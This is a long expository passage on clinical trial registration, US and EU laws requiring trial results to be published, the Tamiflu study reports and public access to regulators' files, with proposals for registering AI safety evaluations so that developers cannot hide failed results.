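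Between 20 May and 11 October 2005, the number of trials in ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73 percent, from 13,153 to 22,714. Ganguli reported in *A Question of Quality* that universities, whose staff depend on publication for their careers, showed the sharpest rise before the 13 September deadline. Some researchers had not known that registration existed. The trial described in *Calcium Supplementation Increases Blood Creatinine Concentration in a Randomized Controlled Trial* was registered on 7 September 2005, six days before the deadline and about two years after the first ethics board had approved the study.

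Many of the new entries had gaps. HealthDay reported that by October 2005 Novartis had completed one important field in only 3 percent of its entries and Merck in 20 percent, while many competitors had completed it every time. Merck answered that it had registered all its later-stage trials. Both statements could be true, since a registered trial's entry can contain little information. The editors treated a trial as unregistered if its entry had missing or uninformative fields. Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007) reported in *Update on Trials Registration* that the registry held more than 40,000 trials by April 2007. They recalled that sponsors had feared the rule would be burdensome and stifle competition.

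In 2007, Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which extended the legal duty to register trials well beyond serious diseases and gave sponsors until 21 days after the first patient enrols. The act still leaves out much research, including phase 1 trials, the small early studies of safety and dosage. Califf and colleagues report that fewer than 15 percent of the registered studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appear to fall under the law. The registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, so most of them must have been registered more because of journals, funders and ethics boards than because of the law.

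### Heart trials before and after 2000

Heart research provides striking evidence that registration changes results. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, while all of the later ones had.

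Kaplan and Irvin suspect that before 2000, researchers picked the best-looking outcome after seeing the data. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to call that measure primary, the success rate might have been about the same as before 2000.

They also tested rival explanations. The share of trials using placebo rose only from 60 to 64 percent, so a shift toward comparing new drugs with effective older ones, which are harder to beat, is an unlikely explanation. Nearly all of the institute's large trials are published, so a greater willingness among journals to print failures is also unlikely to explain the change. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new drug to help. The institute had also taken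 a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. "Registered" here also means registered before publication, which could be long after the trial began. By Kaplan and Irvin's own list, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so several must have been well under way before they could be registered. A low success rate is also less unusual in large trials than it may seem. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials, of which 33, or 28 percent, found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The fall from 57 to 8 percent fits the theory that registration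 stops people choosing outcomes late, but the registry should not be credited with all of it.

### Late entries and switched outcomes

Trials are often registered after they begin, which defeats much of the purpose of registration. Malički and colleagues examined 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities, with final primary measurements between 2014 and 2017. They counted a trial as registered in advance if it was registered by the end of the month it began, a lenient test that 64 percent passed. The share rose from 52 percent for trials completed in 2014 to 71 percent for those completed in 2017.

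Journals still publish trials that were registered late. *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy* reports a trial registered 15 days after the first participant enrolled, which would have met the American legal deadline but not the editors' rule. In the Egyptian surgical trial reported in *Comparing different techniques of uterine artery occlusion during laparoscopic myomectomy*, an ethics committee approved the protocol in October 2024, but the team did not submit its registry entry until December 2025. The article calls the registration retrospective, so readers at least know to rely on the ethics committee's copy of the plan.

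Registering a trial on time doesn't prevent outcome switching if editors and reviewers don't read the entry. In late 2015 the COMPare project at the University of Oxford checked 67 trials in five leading journals, all members of the editors' committee, against the outcomes each trial had specified in advance. It found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction, and that on average the articles reported 76 percent of primary outcomes correctly. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and 23 of the letters were published. Still, the team could find the switched outcomes without a subpoena, while the same comparison in the gabapentin case had to wait for litigation.

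### What an AI developer would register

Three kinds of AI work have a start that a developer could announce: a training run, a safety evaluation and an internal deployment.

A developer could register a training run when it commits the computing power. The entry would give a planned size, a start date and perhaps the list of datasets, which would tie the training-data record to a fixed date. The public would learn that the model exists even if the developer never releases it. Unlike a trial, though, a training run has no outcome that counts as success or failure, so the entry could not expose a switched result.

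Safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or harmful behavior before people rely on it, are the closest match to drug trials. The developer could register one before the first scored run, naming the model version, the test, the number of runs and the score that would count as a failure. On the day access begins, a company could also register an internal deployment, in which its own staff or software agents use a model that the public may never see. Incidents can't be registered in advance, but a register of deployments would let readers of incident logs see whether ten incidents occurred across two deployments or two hundred.

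New York has built a portal that registers companies rather than any of these. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to frontier models, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The statute, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the company's names, offices, main owners and three contacts. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The state will publish a list of the companies that file.

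A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing, and each day of default can bring a $1,000 penalty. Yet the filing covers the developer and its owners rather than its work, like a trial registry that lists drug companies and their shareholders but not their trials. The portal does give the state a contact, which it needs before it can request anything else.

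Other parts of the act come closer to registering work. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must send the state a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They need only give the public a summary in the document that accompanies a new model, and they may redact it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. These reports describe assessments after the company has done them, so a reader cannot tell how many the company planned.

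The EU's AI Act goes further and requires a company that sells a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to enter it in an EU database before putting it on the market. The entry gives the system's purpose, a brief account of its inputs and logic, the countries of sale and whether the company has withdrawn it. It does not list the tests the company ran. The act's closest equivalent to trial registration applies when a company tests an unfinished high-risk system on people in real conditions. The company must register the test with a unique number and a summary of the plan. But by default only the authorities can see that entry, so outside researchers could not use it to look for missing results.

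*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, closer to the medical model, for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to state the exact model version, the number of runs and the results that would prove their conclusion wrong, and to say whether they registered those conditions beforehand. This would make published tests much easier to judge, but it could not reveal tests that developers never mention.

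Studies of people using AI fit a registry more easily. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that assign some participants to use an AI system and others to work without it. These experiments have participants, a start date and an end date, so an ordinary trial registry could include them with few changes. The guidelines urge researchers to fix their analysis in advance and to use the same model version throughout, because an update partway through changes the treatment. Drug trials seldom have this problem because the drug's formulation usually stays the same.

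Voluntary schemes are less promising. In *Accelerate AI Trust*, published in August 2026, Vulcano, Holmes and colleagues asked the clinical research industry to create a registry of how well AI tools work in running trials, including failures, under a steward with no commercial stake. They concede that companies may hold back for fear that regulators will treat a disclosed failure as noncompliance or that rivals will benefit. In 2004, drug companies skipped a third of the registrations the law required, so a voluntary registry would probably collect mostly favorable results.

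Somebody would therefore have to refuse unregistered work. Journals can't, because AI developers publish model reports on their own websites. A state could bar developers from citing an unregistered evaluation in support of a safety claim, and large customers and insurers could do the same in their contracts. Test owners may be best placed to refuse, because developers need their questions. An owner that keeps its questions private and runs the test itself could publish a count of all attempts, including those whose scores the developer wanted to keep private.

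### Ten evaluations, three published

Suppose a developer is about to release model M, which will answer health questions from teenagers. The developer runs ten evaluations, each with a different set of questions, and records how often the model gives unsafe advice. It has decided beforehand that a rate of unsafe advice above 5 percent is a failure. The results are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 15 and 21 percent, so the model passes three evaluations and fails seven, and the developer publishes only the three it passed.

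Without a registry, a school considering buying the system sees three evaluations, all passes, with an average of 3 percent. Those numbers are accurate, but the average across all ten evaluations is 9 percent, and nothing in the report shows that the other seven exist.

With a registry, the school finds ten entries, each listing the 5 percent limit and a date before the first run. It still sees only three scores. The missing seven might be bad, unfinished or uninteresting, and the school can't tell which from the registry. But it can now ask about them, and the developer has to answer or refuse. A regulator investigating a misleading safety claim would also know how many results to demand.

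The developer might instead publish all ten and quietly raise the limit to 10 percent, which turns three passes into six. Readers could catch this from the registry alone, because the original limit is on file. They could also catch the developer adopting a narrower definition of "unsafe" after reading the answers.

Something like this selection has already happened with tests of general ability. In 2025 researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators replied that any developer was free to submit more variants. That may be fair to the companies, but a reader who sees one score can't tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of 27.

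### Cheap, constant and numerous

One objection to registering AI evaluations is that they are easier than drug trials to hide or to register late. A drug trial takes years, costs millions and involves hospitals, ethics boards and patients, any of whom could notice a missing registry entry. An evaluation may take an hour on the developer's own computers with no outside witness, so the developer could run it, look at the score and then register it as if it were new. Disguising when a trial began is much harder because hospital records show when patients enrolled.

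Repeated testing makes this worse. Suppose an unsafe model has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a particular evaluation by luck. If the developer runs it twenty times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Repeating a drug trial twenty times would be prohibitively expensive, but a developer could repeat an evaluation that often in a morning.

The volume of entries is also a burden. ClinicalTrials.gov received a little over 200 new trials a week in 2007, for all of medicine. A single developer that automatically tests every version of its model could exceed that in a day, and few people would read the entries. Sponsors' fears in 2005 proved exaggerated, but they concerned a form that someone fills in once for a study lasting months or years.

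These points rule out registering every run, but not every kind of registration. A developer could instead register a standing protocol that commits it to running ten named evaluations before each release, five times each, on the exact version customers will get, with stated limits. One entry would then cover thousands of runs, and missing results would be visible at each release. Exploratory tests could stay off the register as long as the developer did not cite them as evidence of safety. The journal editors made a similar exemption for phase 1 trials in 2005, but ended it in 2008 because early trials can also reveal dangers.

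A standing protocol does not stop a developer from secretly practising on the registered evaluations. The developer could train the model until it passed them, and the registry would show a clean first attempt. To prevent this, an outside body would have to hold fresh questions and run them itself. Outsiders could also keep details that are dangerous to publish, such as questions about making a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving such details to an independent party, which would then add a statement to the developer's report. For less sensitive tests, the developer could publish a hash of the questions at registration and the questions themselves later. That would prove it had not changed them in the meantime, without letting them leak into training data first.

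Even then, a gap would remain, because a rule against citing unregistered evaluations only affects developers that make safety claims. A developer that said nothing about a particular danger would have nothing to register, much as a drug company that didn't want to publish a trial could ignore the journals' registration requirement. In medicine, the 2007 law partly closed this gap by requiring registration of most later-stage trials of regulated drugs. Neither New York's portal nor the EU's product database names a safety evaluation that every developer must register before running it.

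## Laws that require trial results to be published

For years, sponsors could register and finish a trial without posting the results. Congress tried to close that gap with section 801 of the 2007 FDA Amendments Act, which also widened the duty to register. Sponsors of covered trials must now post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year, whether or not a journal publishes them. Many have missed the deadline, and the FDA's public list of enforcement actions shows no fines.

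### What is due, and when

The law covers what it calls applicable clinical trials. For drugs, these are controlled trials of products the FDA regulates, except phase 1 trials. For devices, they are studies that compare the device with a control, except small feasibility studies. The trial must also have some link to the United States. The duty falls on the sponsor, who can pass it to the lead investigator only if that investigator controls the data and has the right to publish. The law required results from only 92 (8 percent) of the 1,091 California university trials that Malički and colleagues examined, mostly because the others had finished too early to be covered.

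Results are due within one year of the primary completion date, when the last patient makes the final visit for the primary outcome. If that visit in the tarvoxine trial takes place on 15 June 2027, the results are due by 15 June 2028, even if the company is still analysing them.

A company can postpone the deadline for up to two years by certifying that it is seeking FDA approval for the drug or for a new use of it, though results are due sooner if the FDA decides sooner. Sponsors can also request an extension for good cause, or a waiver. These exceptions protect a company's plans from its rivals, but they would also apply to a case much like Paxil. Tarvoxine is already on sale for adults, and doctors may prescribe it to teenagers off-label. If the company seeks approval for teenagers, it could lawfully keep a failed trial's results out of the registry until as late as June 2030 while those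 prescriptions continue.

The sponsor must report the results in tables that show who was in each group at the start, how many patients dropped out, every primary and secondary outcome with its statistical tests, all serious adverse events, and the more common milder ones. It must also disclose any agreement that restricts the investigators from discussing the results. For trials completed since January 2017, it must add a count of deaths from any cause in each group and attach the protocol and the analysis plan. The count of deaths would have been useful in Merck's dementia trials, and the team reanalysing Study 329 never got that trial's analysis plan from GSK.

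Staff at the National Library of Medicine then check the tables for visible errors, such as an outcome without a unit or an analysis of more patients than the trial enrolled. The sponsor has 25 days to correct them. Posting false numbers is a separate violation, but the staff could miss it because they do not compare the tables with patients' records.

Many of these details come from a regulation called the Final Rule. Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, to issue it by September 2010, but HHS did not do so until September 2016. The rule took effect on 18 January 2017. Until then, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials the law covered, so it was hard to show that a particular sponsor had broken it. The rule settled most of those arguments and extended the duty to publish results to trials of products that the FDA has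 never approved.

### From a letter to a fine

When the FDA suspects that results are missing, it sends a pre-notice, a letter asking the sponsor to check its records and post any missing results. According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020), the agency waits 30 days and then reviews the entry. If the results are still missing, it sends and publishes a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. After that, under FDA guidance summarised by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the agency "generally intends to seek civil money penalties". In its letters, the FDA also mentions injunctions and criminal prosecution, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) can withhold grant money.

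Congress set the maximum fine at $10,000, and HHS adjusts it for inflation. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) lists the maximum as $15,107 for all violations in one proceeding, plus $15,107 for each day the violation continues after the 30 days. Those amounts are still current because a government shutdown prevented publication of the price index needed for the next increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

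Suppose the tarvoxine company misses its deadline of 15 June 2028. The FDA sends a formal notice exactly a year later, and the company posts the results a year after that. The daily fine runs for 365 − 30 = 335 days:

335 × $15,107 = $5,060,845

Adding the one-time fine of $15,107 brings the maximum to $5,075,952. The daily fine does not cover the first year of lateness, because it cannot start until the FDA has sent the notice. A sponsor that never receives a notice owes no daily fine, even if it is ten years late.

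The FDA seldom sends noncompliance letters. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), a post on a law firm's blog, counts 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists the eight formal notices and no penalties. It records response letters for six of the notices, dated between three and a half and ten months after the notice. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026. The letter to Duchesnay refers only to "potential noncompliance", so it is a pre-notice.

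FDA officials say they want voluntary compliance and concentrate on the trials that matter most to public health. This approach has some support, because the letters appear to work. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), which has criticized the FDA's record on this, found that formal notices had been highly successful in getting results posted. Few pre-notices led to a formal notice, which may also mean that most recipients complied, although it could equally mean that the FDA let some cases drop. But the FDA sent only 232 letters in thirteen years, about 18 a year, and thousands of trials were late.

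UAEM also petitioned the agency to publish the pre-notices, reasoning that publicity would have some of the effect of a fine. The FDA (2024) answered the petition that February and now posts the full letters on its website.

### Seife v. HHS

In December 2018, Charles Seife and Peter Lurie sued HHS to try to get a court to do what the FDA had not. Seife is a journalist who investigates drug approvals, and Lurie is a former FDA official who runs the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group.

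They objected mainly to a paragraph in the introduction to the Final Rule. There, HHS said that for trials completed before the rule took effect, sponsors had to report results only if the FDA had already approved the product when the trial ended. Because companies win approval by submitting results from finished trials, this exempted nearly a decade of the studies used to support approvals, including those that failed.

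One of Seife's examples was a trial of the antibiotic omadacycline. Paratek had claimed 790 patients for it, but when the company formally ended the trial in 2012, the registry entry listed 143. The FDA approved the drug in 2018, and the results of that trial were not public anywhere. Another example was the key trial of eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug that cost $300,000 to $500,000 a year and that the FDA had approved over its own reviewers' objections. The trial's results appeared in the registry in July 2019, a month after Seife told the court they were missing.

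On 24 February 2020, Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held in her *Memorandum and Order* that the law requires results for every covered trial of a drug that "is approved", and that "is" refers to the present. The government's lawyers had conceded at the hearing that the word is in the present tense. HHS objected that this would impose years of reporting on sponsors after the fact. She replied that sponsors had known of the duty since 2007 and that HHS had created the problem by telling them otherwise.

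Seife and Lurie lost their other claim, which bears more on enforcement. The law requires NIH to add a public notice to a late trial's registry entry, and NIH had never done so. The judge found that NIH has to do this only after the FDA has decided that a sponsor is in violation. Courts generally do not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The FDA had issued no formal notices by the time of the ruling, and it issued its first in April 2021.

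A reader can sue over what the law requires companies to publish, but not over whether the regulator pursues companies that fail to publish it. Seife had standing because he needed information for his work that the law promised to the public, and he could not get it. This is an advantage over discovery, which depends on someone having an ordinary injury to sue over. In *The Lost Decade*, Yang and Largent (2020) called the ruling at least symbolically important, but warned that it would have less practical effect if the government did not enforce it.

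### How many sponsors comply

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre of the University of Oxford measured reporting for the first trials due under the Final Rule. They downloaded the whole registry and applied the rule's criteria to each entry, excluding 666 trials with certificates of delay and any trial whose status they could not establish from public data. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had submitted them on time for 1,722 (40.9 percent) and at some point for 2,686 (63.8 percent). The on-time share had stopped improving in July 2018.

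Adjusted for other differences between trials, a drug company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a non-commercial sponsor outside the US government, such as a university. The government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4 percent. The team also estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines.

The FDA (2026) announced in March 2026 that 29.6 percent of the trials "highly likely" to be covered had no results in the registry. On 30 March it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. The number of recipients that day was over nine times the number of pre-notices the FDA had sent in thirteen years. The messages had no legal force, and some went to sponsors whose submitted results had not passed the library's check.

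| Count | Trials included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeVito and colleagues, September 2019 | 4,209 due under the Final Rule | 40.9% on time; 63.8% at any time |
| Oxford's public tracker, April 2025 | 25,691 due | 78% reported |
| FDA, 2026 | Past the deadline and "highly likely" to be covered | 70.4% with some results |

The 41 percent counts only results reported on time, whereas the FDA's 70.4 percent includes results that arrived years late, so the FDA's figure is better compared with the 63.8 percent reported at any time. Even that comparison favors the later figure, because trials in the 2019 count were at most 20 months past their reporting deadlines, while some in the 2026 count were eight years past theirs. The share reported at any time would rise as trials aged even if no sponsor became more punctual.

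The definitions differ too. DeVito and colleagues published their code and left out doubtful cases, while the FDA's figure comes from an internal analysis that outsiders can't rerun. The tracker's 78 percent dates from a year before the FDA's lower figure, but the gap probably reflects a different choice of trials rather than a decline. Malički and colleagues describe the 78 percent as results posted within a year, but the tracker's headline figure is for trials reported, and the tracker labels late ones separately. The 78 percent therefore probably includes late results, which would leave 40.9 percent as the best on-time figure available for the United States.

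### League tables in Europe and America

European rules required more but had weaker enforcement. The European Commission required sponsors to post results for every trial on the EU Clinical Trials Register within 12 months of completion, with a deadline of 21 December 2016 for older trials, but there was no fine for failing to do so. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found results for 49.5 percent of the 7,274 trials that were due. Companies had posted results for 68 percent of their trials, compared with 11 percent for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors.

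Goldacre's team also ranked sponsors by name on a website that it keeps up to date. In late 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticised British universities and hospital trusts over missing results, and in January 2019 its chairman, Norman Lamb, wrote to them asking for improvement. Reporting by British universities then rose sharply, while universities in several other European countries, under the same rule, lagged well behind. This suggests that the pressure mattered, though nobody can separate the effect of the letters from that of the ranking. University managers who may ignore a percentage on a website for years will answer a member of Parliament who could summon them to explain it in public.

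The American evidence is similar, and it is also hard to tell what caused the improvement. The news site STAT published compliance figures for 40 named institutions, and a follow-up found large gains there. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 162 American academic organisations that had answered a similar survey in 2016 and 2017. The share with a policy on reporting results had risen from 35 to 68 percent, and median staffing for registry work had risen from 0.08 to 0.5 of a full-time post. But the Final Rule took effect between the surveys, and a third of the organisations invited did not reply. After a 2022 audit found that NIH had not made its grant holders comply, the agency also sent more than 300 letters to institutions.

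The American version of the ranking, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, is still running. It lists every overdue trial by sponsor, along with the fines the US government could have imposed and the amount the government has claimed. The institute can compile the list without anyone's cooperation because the registry contains the completion dates. Sponsors are also legally responsible for the accuracy of their own entries, so one that looks late because it typed the wrong date is in breach anyway and has a reason to fix the date.

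Rankings have not been enough to secure compliance in Europe. A newer EU regulation, in force since 2022, leaves penalties to national governments. Bruckner (2026) writes in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that an academic study found that half of medicine trials breached it. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, puts the share of trials reported on time at 48 percent. Twenty health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, in June 2026, and in July it announced measures to improve reporting. Bruckner, who runs the campaign group TranspariMED, thinks the agency has begun to carry them out.

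### What a results law needs

People disagree about why sponsors fail to report, and the remedy depends on the cause. When the FDA sent its messages in 2026, Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, whose experience comes from advising the companies, more often see missed deadlines, staff who have left, unclear responsibility and sponsors that no longer exist.

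Fagan, in *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data*, argues that companies and universities fail to report results for different reasons. A large company with a failed late-stage drug has a motive to hide the failure, and lawyers who would take a fine seriously. A university researcher whose grant has run out has neither the motive nor the lawyers, and preparing the tables can take 40 hours of unpaid work. Fagan proposes paying such researchers $3,000 to $5,000 per trial, funded by insurers, drug companies and AI developers that want bulk access to the data. The Oxford figures fit part of this argument. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest, which seems to reflect staff and routine more than honesty. But overdue company trials were more likely than overdue university trials to stay unreported, perhaps because companies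 were hiding results or had closed.

A missing result is visible only because the registry lists what is due. The deadline runs from a patient's last visit, so nobody has to decide that a trial is late. The penalty is the weak part because it depends on a letter that the FDA usually doesn't send and that no court will order it to send. A better law would start the daily fine at the deadline and automatically put the public notice on the registry entry.

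AI evaluations could have the same list and deadline if developers had to register them. In the earlier example of model M, a law could make the results of all ten registered evaluations due 30 days after release, and outsiders could then rank developers by their overdue results. Summaries of training data could work similarly, because each released model would be an item on the list. Incident logs are harder to track this way, since nobody outside the company knows how many entries to expect, and an empty public record could mean either a safe model or a developer that didn't report its incidents. Retrieval logs grow with every request and never reach a final result, so a law would have to define a reporting period and a statistic before a developer could miss a deadline.

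The fine would also have to be larger. The leading AI developers resemble Fagan's large companies in having lawyers, money and a reason to hide bad results, so penalties ought to work on them. But at the American rate, a full year of daily fines comes to about $5.5 million, which a company earning billions could accept to keep a bad evaluation private. A stronger penalty would be to extend the condition that New York's RAISE Act attaches to its registration filing, so that a large developer with an overdue result could not operate a frontier model in the state.

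## Public access to the files drug regulators hold

A large company can afford a fine for not reporting trial results, but it cannot sell a new drug without approval from regulators, who require the trial data. Regulators therefore hold the most complete trial files outside the companies. Where the law lets the public request those files, outsiders can read data that a company refuses to publish.

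### No file, no approval

If the maker of tarvoxine wanted European approval to treat teenagers, EU law would require its application to include all relevant information, favourable or not. The company would submit a clinical study report for each trial, with the protocol, the analysis plan and tables of results. Assessors would then send questions, which the company would have to answer before it could get approval. The agency would keep the file in its archive regardless of what journals published about the trials.

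IQWiG, the German institute that assesses drugs for the public health insurance system, has measured how much more these reports contain. Its staff looked for 12 items, such as the method of random assignment and the adverse events, in the documents behind 16 of its assessments. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, 101 study reports gave complete information on 90 percent of the items, compared with 51 percent for registry reports and 46 percent for journal articles. The three sets of documents did not cover the same trials, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. IQWiG cannot withhold approval, so it lacked leverage when it assessed the antidepressant reboxetine, and the manufacturer handed over the relevant reports only after an intense public debate.

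For decades, regulators kept these reports confidential. The FDA publishes its own reviewers' analyses of the drugs it approves, the kind of document Turner and colleagues used. But according to *Open data 5 years on*, the agency treats the sponsors' study reports, with few exceptions, as confidential commercial information. In 2018 it started a pilot that invited companies to volunteer reports for publication. One company took part, with one drug, and the FDA ended the pilot in 2020.

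### What the Tamiflu reports contained

Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, is a flu drug that governments stockpiled in case of a pandemic. Britain spent about £424 million on its stock, and the United States spent more than $1.3 billion on flu antivirals. Officials hoped the drug would keep people out of hospital. Much of the evidence that it would came from a 2003 article that pooled ten Roche trials, eight of which Roche had never published in full. Among patients with confirmed flu, the article reported 55 percent fewer chest complications needing antibiotics and 59 percent fewer hospital admissions.

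Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on that article in its own 2006 review. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that the reviewers had not seen most of the trials behind the article. The reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement that they would have had to keep secret, and they declined. The company then sent excerpts and publicly promised to release the full reports. More than two years later, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) wrote in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* that they still had not received them.

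In January 2011 the reviewers asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) instead. Within four months it sent them 16 unredacted reports totaling 25,453 pages. The reports differed from the published articles in ways that readers of the articles could not have detected. The two most cited articles on treatment mentioned no serious adverse events related to the drug, but the reports listed ten serious events, three of them possibly related. Pneumonia was often diagnosed from what patients told trial staff, without an X-ray. The antibody tests also suggested that the drug might interfere with the body's response to infection, which matters because the 2003 article counted only patients whose tests confirmed flu.

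Roche released the remaining reports in 2013 after a long public campaign by the reviewers and the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. GlaxoSmithKline supplied its reports on a similar drug, zanamivir. The Cochrane review of April 2014 used 107 of these study reports instead of the journal articles. Its formal analysis covered 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants and 26 zanamivir trials with 14,628.

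| Outcome of treatment with oseltamivir | Finding in the 2014 review |
|---|---|
| Time until adults' symptoms first eased | 16.8 hours shorter (6.3 days instead of 7) |
| Adults admitted to hospital | No significant difference from placebo |
| Pneumonia, by any definition | One case fewer per 100 people treated; no significant effect in the trials that used a detailed diagnostic form |
| Nausea in adults | One extra case per 28 people treated |
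| Vomiting in adults | One extra case per 22 people treated |

Roche disputed the conclusions. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues published an analysis in *The Lancet* of patient-level data from nine trials, paid for by a foundation that had received money from Roche. They found that among patients with confirmed flu, 0.6 percent of those on the drug were admitted to hospital, compared with 1.7 percent of those on placebo. Cochrane had counted everyone who entered the trials with flu-like symptoms, which is closer to what a doctor faces, since doctors rarely wait for a test. Counting only infected patients is a better test of what the drug does to flu, provided that the drug doesn't change who tests positive. The two sides still disagree about that, but they now argue over the same trials, which nobody outside Roche could do in 2009.

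### From requests to publication in Europe

The EMA had earlier refused a 2007 request from Danish researchers for its reports on two slimming drugs. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies and who found in 2010 that the refusal was maladministration. That November the agency adopted a policy of releasing study reports on request. The policy applied a 2001 EU regulation that gives people in the EU a right to see documents held by EU bodies, including documents that companies have submitted. The regulation has exceptions for commercial interests, privacy and decisions still in progress.

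Regulators accepted public access in principle, with some reservations. In *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (2012), Eichler, Abadie and colleagues at the EMA and three national agencies said that the old secrecy was neither desirable nor realistic, but they worried about patients' privacy and about poor reanalyses by people with vested interests. The volume of requests was another problem. *Open data 5 years on*, which follows 12 requests, found that the EMA took longer to fulfil them over time and tended to release smaller batches.

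Two drug companies, AbbVie and InterMune, sued in 2013 to stop the agency from releasing their reports. A judge froze the releases, a higher court lifted the freeze, and both companies eventually dropped their cases. In October 2014 the agency went further by adopting Policy 0070. For applications submitted from January 2015, it would publish the clinical reports itself once it had finished with the application, even if the company had withdrawn it or the agency had refused approval. Companies would propose redactions and anonymise patients' details, and the agency would make the final decision.

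The first reports appeared in October 2016. In 2018 the agency suspended publication because Brexit was forcing it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for COVID-19 products but did not resume publishing other reports until 2023. The agency could suspend publication because it had written the policy itself, but it had no such power over the right to request documents, which comes from legislation.

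The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld that right in January 2020, when it ruled on two appeals that were the main legal challenge to it. PTC Therapeutics wanted to withhold a study report on its conditionally approved drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and MSD wanted to withhold toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. According to the court's press release, the EMA had decided to disclose the reports with some redactions after authorising the products. The redactions in PTC's report included batch numbers, a laboratory method and discussions with the FDA.

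cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, from a European policy institute, notes that the person asking for PTC's report was another drug company. PTC argued that the whole report deserved a presumption of confidentiality. The court refused to apply one. A company that objects must point to particular passages and explain how their release would harm it, and the danger must be reasonably foreseeable. PTC had described the report as a whole as valuable know-how, which was too general. The company also invoked the exception for unfinished decisions, but the authorisation procedure had already closed.

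A rival could still learn something useful from a released report, perhaps enough to help it win approval in a country that does not protect the original company's data. The court allowed companies to object on this ground if they can document the risk.

### Canada drops the confidentiality agreement

In Canada, a 2014 statute known as Vanessa's Law, after a teenager who died while taking a heartburn drug, let the health minister disclose confidential drug information to people working to protect public health. In early 2016 Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, asked Health Canada, the regulator, for trial data on three HPV vaccines, Tamiflu and Relenza (zanamivir). According to an account from his side in BMJ (2018), Health Canada took months to agree that he met the law's conditions, then insisted that he sign a confidentiality agreement. He refused, and Health Canada rejected the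 request.

In July 2018, in *Doshi v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court of Canada ordered Health Canada to release the data to Doshi, a researcher, without a confidentiality agreement. Health Canada had imposed the agreement as a blanket rule, without weighing the law's aim of greater transparency or Doshi's freedom of expression. Confidentiality would have defeated much of the purpose of releasing the data, since a reviewer who finds hidden harms needs to show other people the evidence.

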